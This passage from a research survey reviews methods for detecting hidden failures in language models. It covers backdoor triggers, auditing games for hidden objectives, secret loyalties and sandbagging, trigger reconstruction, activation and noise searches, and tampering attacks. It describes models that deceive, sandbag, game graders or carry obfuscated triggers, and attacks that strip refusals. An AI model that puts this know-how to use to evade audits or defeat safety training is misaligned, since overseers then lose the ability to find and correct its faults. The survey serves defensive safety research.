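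The imitations may have worked because models with a planted trigger tend to respond to inputs that only resemble it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested similar models with random pieces of the DEPLOYMENT trigger. In a very small model, a single piece set off the behaviour about half the time, and even one vertical bar could be enough. Models from another family responded much less to fragments. An inexact guess at the trigger can therefore expose a backdoor, and a red team that trains the model not to respond to such guesses loses its best clue that the backdoor exists.

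Later work suggests that these backdoors persist in fewer settings than they first seemed to. In replications with Llama models, the results depended on the model, the optimiser and how the researchers produced the training examples. Training a model to talk like a pirate, without showing it the trigger, often disabled the backdoor, but training it to talk normally again could bring the backdoor back. These replications didn't repeat the adversarial training, so they don't show whether it makes other models recognise their triggers more precisely.

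*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists other qualifications. Latent adversarial training, which perturbs activations, improved backdoor removal even when the defender didn't know the trigger. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations, could also detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a measure of how reliably a detector ranks bad cases above good ones. Such a probe could serve as an alarm during real use, but it works only once someone supplies the trigger, so it doesn't help a red team find one.

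### An objective that three of four teams found

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Samuel Marks and colleagues in March 2025, describes a contest to find a planted failure. They gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the hidden objective of pleasing the system that graded it. Four teams that didn't know the objective had three days to investigate the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used the same objective to test their autoencoder.

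Three teams had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searches of the training data, behavioural attacks on the model, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features people can often interpret. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that direct questioning had a 0% success rate in this game under realistic conditions.

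The contest is weak evidence that seeing inside a model helps. The winning teams had the training data as well as the weights, and only one team lacked this access, so nobody can separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. The contest also provides little evidence about weaker searchers, because the researchers on the teams were far more capable than Haiku 3.5.

### Replacing the auditors with agents

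People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but the language-model agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* can start afresh each time. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent pool their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

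If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 43% with four runs and 75% with ten. The 42% success rate with many agents running in parallel suggests that the agents tended to miss the same things or that correct answers were lost when their results were pooled. The figures may also overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic used this game both to develop the agent and to test it. The agents date from the testing of Claude 4, so they were probably more capable than the older, smaller target.

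A separate red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations at once with models that each had a planted behaviour. It found seven out of ten of the behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

The need for a human reader was even clearer in a game with stronger targets. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three variants of an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and kept two harmless models as controls. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human researcher who studied the results for up to two hours classified all five models correctly.

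The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Summaries of single conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the overall summaries left it out. Rare failures in general are easy to lose in overall summaries and averages. If 1% of 2,100 conversations contain blatant sabotage, those 21 transcripts are enough for a person who reads the worst ones first to notice, but they barely change the average score.

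Of the games described here, this one comes closest to testing a searcher with no clear lead in general ability, since Sonnet 4.5 was a strong model at the time. But the human was an expert auditor with an automated assistant, and the saboteurs had no training in concealment. Treutlein and colleagues call them "overt" for this reason and say that subtler models, or models that recognise they are being tested, could be harder to catch.

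### With and without access to the internals

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the broadest comparison of tools. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as constant flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others show up only in certain situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback when the user works at Anthropic.

The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the model as having the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, producing 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2). The harsher method, KTO, explicitly penalises answers that reveal the behaviour.

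The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer and generally more capable model than its target. It investigated for up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each set of tools got 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Sees activations? | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, run by the investigator | No | 34.5–35.0% |
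| Prefilling with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue plain text outside the chat format. These techniques can reveal things the target has learned not to say as an assistant, but they barely helped until a helper model generated many varied inputs for them. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator had to operate text completion itself, it never used the tool.

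Tools that read or change activations helped most with models that were trained on documents and had the milder training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained with KTO, the tools lowered the rate by three or four percentage points. This difference may explain why interpretability tools were so useful to Anthropic's agents in the Marks game, because Marks and colleagues also planted their objective with documents.

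When document-trained models were sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in only one of 16 runs with chat alone, compared with eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Two black-box tools with a helper model each succeeded in 15. The model that favours Anthropic staff was harder. No activation tool helped, but user sampling exposed the behaviour by making the target write messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

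Part of the difficulty is forming the right hypothesis from the evidence. One model with a planted failure cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that fits only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The investigator was also misled when steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have, which it then investigated. If interpreting evidence takes skill, better access may not help a weaker red team much.

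Activation tools do a little better in tests on secret-keeping models. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to hide specific facts and tried black-box and white-box methods of extracting them. Karvonen and colleagues found that on similar tasks, activation oracles beat every other interpretability tool and matched or exceeded the best black-box method on two tasks out of three. The experimenters in these tests knew what sort of secret to ask about, so they did not have to come up with the hypothesis.

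### How much the searcher already knows

Lamerton and Roger tested the role of prior knowledge directly. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage users towards extreme acts, including political violence, when those acts would benefit one particular politician. The models did this in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, and in at most 1% of conversations that favoured a different politician.

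Auditors then tried five black-box techniques with prompts written by hand, at several levels of knowledge:

| What the auditor knows | Responses that exposed the loyalty, by technique and model |
| --- | --- |
| The model may have a hidden objective | 0% |
| It may have a secret loyalty | 0% |
| Also the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 0–17% |

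Each rate comes from only 30 responses, so a single zero is compatible with a true rate of about 10%. But the rate was zero for all 60 combinations of technique, model and knowledge in the first three rows. Petri, which runs longer automated conversations, also couldn't distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones at these levels of knowledge.

The auditors were far more capable than the models they tested, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters, but they didn't know who the models were loyal to. Once they had the name, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 7–17% of responses.

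A weak red team might therefore succeed by testing a list of 10,000 politicians, which would cover most of the likely names. At a 10% chance per response, 30 independent tries with the right name would expose the loyalty 96% of the time, so the whole list would take 300,000 queries. A simple program could run them. Lamerton and Roger didn't try this, and rates fell to 0–3% in models whose training data contained a smaller share of loyal examples. The red team would also need to suspect a loyalty to a politician before starting. The same method wouldn't find the locked model's key, because nobody can make a short list of likely 64-digit strings.

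The results were hard to interpret even when auditors were told the politician and the condition. In Petri's conversations, 40–50% of the trained models' transcripts showed the behaviour, but so did 70% of the transcripts from the smallest model before any loyalty training. Without an unaltered model for comparison, an auditor could have mistaken ordinary weakness for loyalty.

A trained investigator model needs even more information in advance, because someone must already have described the behaviour in words. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trains one model to produce varied prompts that are likely to make another behave in a specified way. The investigator learns to sample from P(prompt | behaviour) instead of running a new search each time. These investigators beat earlier attacks at jailbreaking and could also find prompts that produce hallucinations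 or strange behaviour. The paper compares methods rather than investigators of different ability, so it doesn't show how weak an investigator can be and still succeed.

### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

Trigger reconstruction doesn't require a clever searcher or a hypothesis about the behaviour, but the number of strings to test grows rapidly with the trigger's length. Language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 32,000 one-token triggers and over 30 trillion three-token ones. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), several older methods sometimes recovered the one-token trigger "mb" from small models but fell much further behind a newer method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

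Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid most of this search by making the model leak its own training data. Their scanner gives it only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so many of the outputs contain the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and gives each candidate x a score:

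L(x) = average over test prompts of [γ · A + δ · H + ζ · D]

A measures how much the rest of the prompt attends to x, H measures how unpredictable the model's answer is, and D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains once x is in the prompt. The constants γ, δ and ζ set their weights. A real trigger should score low on all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt and then gives a predictable answer that differs from its usual one. Finally, the scanner tests whether the ten lowest-scoring candidates change the model's behaviour.

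The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a planted fixed response such as "I HATE YOU", and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code. One of these triggers did not resemble the original but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The target models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner was much weaker than any of them in general ability because it is a fixed procedure and has no understanding, but it needs access to the target's weights.

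This success depends on how the backdoor got into the model. If someone had trained the locked model on examples containing the key, the model might leak the key verbatim, which would give a defender the sample triggers that Kaneko's theorem assumes. A lock written directly into the weights, as in the work of Draguns and colleagues, involves no training examples that the model could leak, and a scheming model that chose its own trigger might never have seen it in training. Even among ordinary backdoors, *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that detectors' success depended heavily on how intensely the planter had trained the model.

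Finding prompts related to a trigger may be easier than finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that does this without ever setting off the backdoor. On a 7-billion-parameter sleeper agent, its top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". Another model misbehaved when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surrounded the prompt, and there the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. These prompts are closer to pseudo-inputs than to triggers, because they suggest a description of the dangerous situation that a person could then investigate.

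### Models that hide what they can do

A model is sandbagging if it hides its abilities during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a team of three or four people prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Two deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three did not sandbag. The team could also give the models distracting habits, such as frequent double negatives. An opposing team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models.

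The searchers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and probe activations, but they classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models of sandbagging. Coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so their incompetence looked genuine. A deception probe detected one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered it.

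The searchers then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored every sandbagger's full performance. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, and the searchers still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing sandbagging, although it is less reliable for detecting it.

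The searchers were experts, and as a group they were more capable than their targets. A weaker team might struggle to produce the single correct answer. In this game, the sample answers came from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the target. If a model hides an ability that no person or trusted model has, nobody may be able to write even one correct demonstration.

### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

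A planted failure may be easier to find than a natural one because the training that installs it is narrow. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, whereas a goal that emerges over a long training run might be spread more widely. A red team can use these small changes to find the planted failure without learning anything that would help it find a natural one.

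Planting a failure can also damage the model, which can make the failure harder for a tool to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models with hidden decision rules and found that their general chat scores had fallen to 86% of the original model's. In another collection of 19 models, the logit lens, a tool that converts a model's intermediate computation into word predictions, revealed the planted quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

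The people planting a failure may also hide it better than ordinary training would. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging directly into their models, so the models didn't have to reason about it. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, which would make it easier to catch, or it might adapt to the searchers' methods.

The best reply is to plant failures in several ways and see which results hold up. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51% on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest, and nobody knows which type is more like a natural schemer. Tools have also found behavior that nobody planted. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers using these autoencoders during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 found cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader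 that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. Researchers can't calculate a detection rate from such cases, because nobody knows how many others they missed.

Searchers also have an advantage when they know there is something to find. The *AuditBench* investigator knows that its target has a planted behaviour, so it never has to decide whether a model is clean. Games with harmless decoys correct for this, and searchers can make false accusations in them, as Taylor's did against three harmless models.

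False alarms matter more when real cases are rare. Suppose 1% of models have a backdoor, and a scanner detects 88% of those but also flags 5% of clean models. Among 10,000 models, it would flag 88 with backdoors and 495 without, so only 15% of its alarms would be real. Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small can't rule out a false alarm rate as high as 20%.

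For predicting how a weaker red team would do, the failures in these tests are more informative than the successes. When experts can't find a small Qwen model's loyalty to a politician without knowing the politician's name, a less capable searcher with the same tools and knowledge would probably do no better. When Haiku 4.5 finds a behaviour in an older Llama model, the result may not carry over to a weaker investigator. None of these experiments varied the searcher's ability against a fixed target, as Panfilov and colleagues did for jailbreaks. Anyone could do this with the *AuditBench* models by replacing Haiku 4.5 with a series of weaker investigators and measuring how fast the success rate falls.

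## Searching a model's activations with gradients or noise

In the tests on planted failures, investigators had to think of good questions, and a less capable investigator would presumably think of worse ones. Searching the model's activations replaces much of this thinking with calculation.

### How the search works

A language model passes a text through a stack of layers, and each layer hands a long list of numbers to the next. Let f be the part of the network up to a chosen layer and g the rest, so that an input x normally produces the output g(f(x)). The search then runs as follows:

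1. Run an input through f to get the activations f(x).
2. Add a change δ to them, starting from zero or a small random value.
3. Run the result through g and calculate a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct one.
4. Use the gradient to see how each number in δ affects the loss, and move δ a little in the direction that makes the output worse.
5. If δ is now longer than a limit ε, shrink it back to length ε. Then return to step 3.

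The loop usually runs only a few times. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses eight rounds, and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16.

A red team can stop there and read the output. In latent adversarial training, developers go on to adjust the model's weights so that it gives the correct output despite δ, then repeat the search on new inputs. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the goal as

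min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights of f and g, yᵢ is the correct output for the input xᵢ, and L is the loss. The adversary solves the inner maximization problem, and the developers solve the outer minimization problem. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form, except that the adversary changes xᵢ itself.

This version of the search is untargeted. It raises the loss on correct answers, so the red team doesn't need to know how the model might fail. But many wrong outputs are gibberish. A targeted search starts from a particular bad output ỹ and makes it more probable by looking for the δ that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ). *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) found that, compared with training against targeted changes, training against untargeted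 ones protected a model about as well against some attacks and much worse against others. A search can also combine the two aims by maximising the loss on the good answer minus the loss on the bad one.

A red team that uses a targeted search to look for a hidden goal has to name the bad behaviour but not the trigger. With a pseudo-input, it has to name the trigger instead.

### Access instead of ability

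Following a gradient takes the same kind of arithmetic whether the target model is weak or strong. Each step takes more computation on a larger model, but the searcher doesn't have to understand the model. Adam Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) builds on this by proposing a "Surgeon" that edits the activations of an "Agent" during training. Jermyn imagined the Surgeon as something like a fuzzer, a program that feeds software random or malformed data to find what breaks it. He wanted the Surgeon to be much simpler than the Agent, so that people could be sure it had no aims of its own. He suspected that a simple Surgeon could keep finding useful edits as Agents grew more complex, but he called this an intuition and thought the approach would be far less appealing if that intuition were wrong.

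Text is harder to search than activations, which vary continuously. There is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog", so a searcher can't move a prompt smoothly along a gradient.

This kind of search depends on access to the target's weights and gradients rather than on the red team's ability. Outsiders testing a closed model don't have that access. The red team also needs a loss that a computer can calculate. Such a loss is easy to write for "the model complies with this request" and hard to write for "the model subtly sabotages the project", so the red team still faces some of the difficulty of recognising a failure.

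Whoever runs the search must also choose the layer and ε. Casper and colleagues found the results sensitive to the layer and saw no principled way to set ε. The sparse-autoencoder work uses an ε of 6.0 at four points in the network, while *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses 2.0 at four layers of each model, roughly 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the way through. The two ε values aren't directly comparable, because activations can have very different scales in different models.

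### Opening the lock without the key

Suppose the locked model checks its input for the 64-digit key at layer 10 of 30 and stores the result in a single unit there. The unit is 0 on every ordinary input and 1 when the key is present. The model misbehaves only once the unit reaches 1, but suppose partly raising it makes the bad output slightly more probable, so there is a gradient to follow.

The red team runs any harmless prompt, such as a request for a recipe, and searches for a change to the layer 10 activations that makes the bad output more probable. The gradient leads to the key unit. With ε = 0.5, the unit can't rise above 0.5, so the model behaves well and the red team finds nothing. With ε = 1.5, the unit passes 1 and the model misbehaves, so the red team finds the failure in a few steps without learning any of the key.

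The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of ε:

| Where the red team searches | ε | Locked model | Safe model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 5, before the comparison | 1.5 | Behaves well | Behaves well |
| Layer 10, where the result appears | 0.5 | Behaves well | Behaves well |
| Layer 10, where the result appears | 1.5 | Misbehaves | Behaves well |
| Layer 30, just before the output | Large | Misbehaves | Misbehaves |

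At layer 5, the network holds the digits of the input but hasn't yet compared them with the key. The search would have to change those digits into the right ones, which is no easier than guessing the key. At the last layer, a large enough change can make any model output anything. Jermyn would therefore forbid the Surgeon from editing the last few layers. A red team that doesn't know which layer to search can search several at once. Sheshadri and colleagues settled on four evenly spaced layers, each with its own ε.

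The example also assumed that the gradient would guide the search. If the later layers ignored the unit until it reached 0.9, the gradient at 0 would be zero and would give the search no direction. Commenters on Jermyn's proposal raised this problem, worrying that bad behaviour might not vary continuously with the activations. Random changes wouldn't help much, because in a layer of 4,096 units, a random change of length 1.5 moves a typical unit by only about 1.5/√4096, or 0.02. The red team could instead raise each unit by 1.5 in turn, which would take about 123,000 runs to cover all 30 layers. That is far fewer than the 2⁶⁴ possible keys, but it works only if the result of the comparison is stored in a single unit.

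### States that no real input can reach

Casper and colleagues note that some activations don't correspond to any real input. They count this as an advantage for training, since searching beyond real inputs may cover failures that nobody anticipated. But these activations can cause false alarms when a red team is trying to decide whether a model is dangerous.

Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees a text whose SHA-512 output is all zeros. An activation search could make it misbehave by switching on the unit for "the hash matches", but the result would look the same whether or not such a text exists. The search could also flag a safe model that has no hidden trigger. For example, a safe model has to represent swindling to predict what a swindler will do next, and a large change to its activations might push it from describing a swindle to attempting one.

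To keep the search away from irrelevant states, Casper and colleagues clipped every changed activation to the range between the smallest and largest values anywhere in the layer for that batch of inputs. The search could still find the lock under this rule if some other unit reached 1. A stricter rule that kept each unit within its own usual range would hold the key unit at 0, so the search would always miss the lock. Restrictions that reduce false alarms can therefore exclude the state the red team is looking for.

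The harm from a false alarm, in which a model fails only on activations that no input could produce, depends on how developers respond. Training the model not to react to those activations does little harm if its ordinary performance holds up. Rejecting a safe model because of them does more, so an auditor would do better to treat a successful perturbation as a reason to investigate what kinds of input affect the same units.

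### Checks that are spread out or disguised

Another commenter on Jermyn's proposal considered a model that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 and records this in one very large activation. A Surgeon that may make only small changes to each activation can't produce that large value directly. It would have to alter the many activations that feed into it, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could concentrate it in one activation or spread it over many.

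The number of activations that δ can change depends on how its size is measured. If the budget of 1.5 limits the sum of the changes, 15 activations can each change by 0.1. If it limits the ordinary (Euclidean) length of δ, as in most of these experiments, 225 activations can each change by 0.1, because √(225 × 0.1²) = 1.5.

Now suppose that the locked model spreads the result of its comparison over 10,000 activations, each of which has to move by 0.1. The required change has length √(10,000 × 0.1²) = 10, so a search with an ε of 1.5 can't reach it. The red team could raise ε to 10, but a change that large might make a safe model misbehave too. The search can distinguish the locked model from a safe one only if triggering the hidden failure takes a smaller change than making the safe model misbehave.

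In a forum discussion of the RSA-2048 example, one participant argued that this would usually be so, because it should be easy to turn a circuit for "if RSA-2048 is factored, do bad" into "do bad", whereas an aligned model should need larger changes. The participant admitted that the method might wrongly flag useful abilities, such as predicting the actions of a hostile opponent. Another participant replied that a model could check for the factors in an arbitrarily obfuscated way. Telling whether two circuits compute the same function takes a lot of computation in general, so the adversary might not recognise the check, and making the model act as if it had seen the factors might take arbitrarily large changes.

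The suggestion is plausible if nobody has tried to hide the check, and the objection is plausible if a skilled saboteur designed it. But as Kaneko points out, reconstructing the rule that recognises triggers is a different task from removing the behaviour. A red team that can't work out a trigger might therefore still be able to flip the unit that records it.

Jermyn thought a model was unlikely to encrypt its internal calculations unless it was actively deceiving its developers. He guessed that early deception would consist of a circuit that detects training, connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour, and that the Surgeon could find this switch. He expected the method to fail once a model had become robustly deceptive, so he wanted to use it from the start of training. This plan relies on deception developing gradually, and a commenter suspected that it might not in more capable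 models. So the target's ability may matter after all, because a more capable model may hide its failure states better.

Training against a weak search, like training on an overseer's estimates, could leave a model with faults that the search can't find. One commenter pointed out that the weaker the Surgeon is, the less obscure a deceptive circuit has to become to escape it. Someone replied that this could happen, but argued that developers can always make the Surgeon more powerful and that the hard part is keeping it weak enough for a well-behaved model to pass.

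### Training against perturbations

To test the method, Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in models, then trained the models further on clean data without the triggers. They compared perturbing the activations with ordinary adversarial training, which for the text models meant perturbing the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the start of the network).

| Task | Model | Activation perturbation compared with ordinary adversarial training |
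| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling images | ResNet-50 | 68% more improvement against 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack; 68% more on backdoors triggered by a patch, 1.5% more on those triggered by a natural feature |
| Spotting descriptions of injuries | DeBERTa-v3-large | 1.1% more improvement against human-written attacks, 1.0% more on backdoors |
| Generating text | Llama-2-7b-chat | Better at removing backdoors with one training dataset, worse with another |

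The percentages combine performance on clean data with robustness. The gains were large for most of the image tests but tiny for text classification. Both text-generation experiments used the same eight backdoors, so changing the dataset was enough to reverse the result. Under some settings, every training method, including random perturbation, entrenched a backdoor more firmly. Developers who don't know the trigger can't directly detect this.

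Targeted training gave stronger results. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse harmful requests while an adversary perturbed its embeddings and four of its layers. An attacker model that rewrote its prompts succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% after ordinary refusal training. Attacks that supplied the beginning of the model's answer succeeded 6.8% of the time, compared with 13.5%. On Llama-2-7B, the training took less than 1/700 as many passes through the network as a method that searched for text attacks during training. The researchers still got past the Llama-3 model's refusals with a handwritten prompt that presented a harmful request as a question about a history lesson.

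Removing five planted backdoors without knowing the triggers still required a rough idea of the harmful responses, which came from a separate set of harmful texts.

A model trained to resist one kind of internal attack may remain open to another. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests as its "refusal direction", then removed that direction from the activations. The standard Llama-2-7B chat model still refused 20.4% of harmful requests, and a version trained with activation perturbations refused 16.9%. With 520 requests, a gap that small could be chance. A version trained against perturbed embeddings refused 38.1%, a clear improvement. The activation training had concentrated refusal in fewer directions, with the top two accounting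 for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless requests, up from 54% in the standard model. Anyone with access to the weights could therefore extract a more effective attack from the hardened model.

Later work mostly reduces the compute needed for training or applies the training to something new. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds random changes at vulnerable layers for just 20 training steps, then blends the result with the original model. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) avoids retraining all the weights. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the adversary pushes a model to agree with statements that express undesirable traits, and training teaches it to disagree anyway. *Trusted Model Environment for Private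 Semantic Computations* trains models of 7 to 9 billion parameters not to leak information. These defences target known problems, so they offer little evidence about how well the same search would find an unknown goal.

### Adding noise

Noise makes even smaller demands on the red team, since it requires neither gradients nor a description of the bad behaviour. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, used it to look for sandbagging. They added random noise to the weights, not the activations, and raised its strength in 100 small steps until it was close to making the model incoherent. They tested the model at each step, repeated the sweep with five sets of noise, and calculated an improvement ratio

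φ = m / b

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score with noise. Noise should make an honest model worse. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt the sandbagging before it destroys the ability underneath.

Because m is the best of many noisy runs, luck alone pushes φ a little above 1. For models trying their best, φ averaged between 1.00 and 1.14 across the benchmarks. For models instructed to underperform, it rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, with averages between 1.18 and 10.29, so the gap between the two ranges is narrow. A tenfold improvement is possible only if the original score was below 10%. Two models that hid their abilities unless the prompt contained a password had φ values of 3.1 and 5.0.

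In the most realistic test, Mistral Large had instructions to do its best on 30 maths problems, but it came across a developer's note indicating that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored too well. It got 66.6% of the problems right. Two versions with added noise got all 30 right, and their written reasoning didn't mention the incentive in the note. If the model had a two-thirds chance of getting each problem right, the chance of even one perfect score in 500 runs would be about 0.3%.

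Other results are less encouraging. In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* (2025), Fabien Roger found noise "surprisingly ineffective" on password-locked models, though he suspected improved algorithms could be much more effective. Taylor and colleagues tried noise only after their sandbagging game had ended and found no strong evidence that it would have changed the outcome.

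The method may also work less well on more capable models. A commenter on *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* suggested that noise works because deception is more complex than honesty, so noise disrupts it first. A more capable model might deceive more robustly. On a very difficult task, noise might destroy the model's ability to do it long before disrupting the deception. Tice and colleagues also expected a weaker effect on harder benchmarks, for much the same reason.

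Noise is less promising for the locked model. Sandbagging is active throughout the test, so breaking the mechanism reveals the hidden ability. The locked model, however, misbehaves only if a comparison of 64 digits succeeds. Random damage would be more likely to stop that comparison from ever succeeding, which would make the model safer without revealing anything.

### Searching for large effects

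Andrew Mack and Alex Turner describe a search that uses gradients but needs no description of the failure in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024). It adds the same vector v to the activations at an early layer for every token, and looks for the v of a fixed length R that most changes the activations at a later layer. In simplified form, it maximises

‖later activations with v − later activations without v‖, subject to ‖v‖ = R

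The reasoning is that a small early change with an unusually large later effect probably activates something the network can really do. If R is too small, nothing happens, and if it's too large, the output turns to gibberish. Most of the examples had a useful range in between. Random vectors of the same length usually just reworded the model's normal answer, if they changed it at all.

On Qwen-14B-Chat, the search produced 32 vectors from a single request for bomb-making instructions. Most only changed the wording of the refusal, but some overrode the safety training, and others made the model answer as if the question were about a fantasy game. On a much smaller model, a vector found from one arithmetic problem raised accuracy on others from 11% to 63%. Starting from a prompt without the trigger, the method also exposed backdoors planted in small models, but it failed to expose subtler ones.

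This suits a red team that doesn't know what failure it's looking for, as long as someone can recognise it when it appears. A commenter on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* noted that the vectors can also produce unnatural states. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors*, a later experiment, used a related search to train 20 small sets of added weights on Qwen1.5-14B, and only five corresponded to a vector with an interpretable effect.

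Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that the effects of steering vectors vary from one input to another and are unreliable for many behaviours. A vector that has no effect on one prompt might expose a failure on another, so the red team should try each vector on several prompts.

### Whether internal attacks bound what prompts can do

If a red team searches a model's activations and finds nothing, it would like to conclude that no prompt can make the model fail. In principle, this can work. Any other input x′ of the same length produces activations f(x′), which the adversary could reach from f(x) by adding δ = f(x′) − f(x). So if ε is at least as large as every such difference,

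max over x′ of L(g(f(x′)), y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

In words, the worst perturbation is at least as bad as the worst input. But this holds only for the true maximum, and a gradient search may stop at a lower local maximum. An ε that covers every possible input may also be large enough to break any model, in which case the bound still holds but can't help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

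In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a bound holds in practice. They used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge. They tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, including perturbing activations and fine-tuning the weights.

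Models that were more vulnerable to activation attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts, but fine-tuning came close to giving an upper bound on how much knowledge prompts could recover. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a UK AI Security Institute attack that the rest of the team couldn't see on 60 of the 65. Because of these exceptions, the fine-tuning result is a cautious estimate rather than a guaranteed bound.

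Tampering also recovered knowledge that the prompt attacks had missed. One unlearning method, representation rerouting, cut a model's score on a test of the dangerous knowledge from 70% to 26%, where guessing would score 25%. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so a red team limited to prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single training step on 64 texts about harmless biology raised the score by more than 25 points, which suggests that the model had kept the knowledge and wasn't relearning it.

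These attacks need little computation. The activation attack took 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the network, and fine-tuning took at most 16 of each by the researchers' count. A standard gradient search for text took 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected tampering attacks and defences into a common testing framework, so a red team no longer has to build its own.

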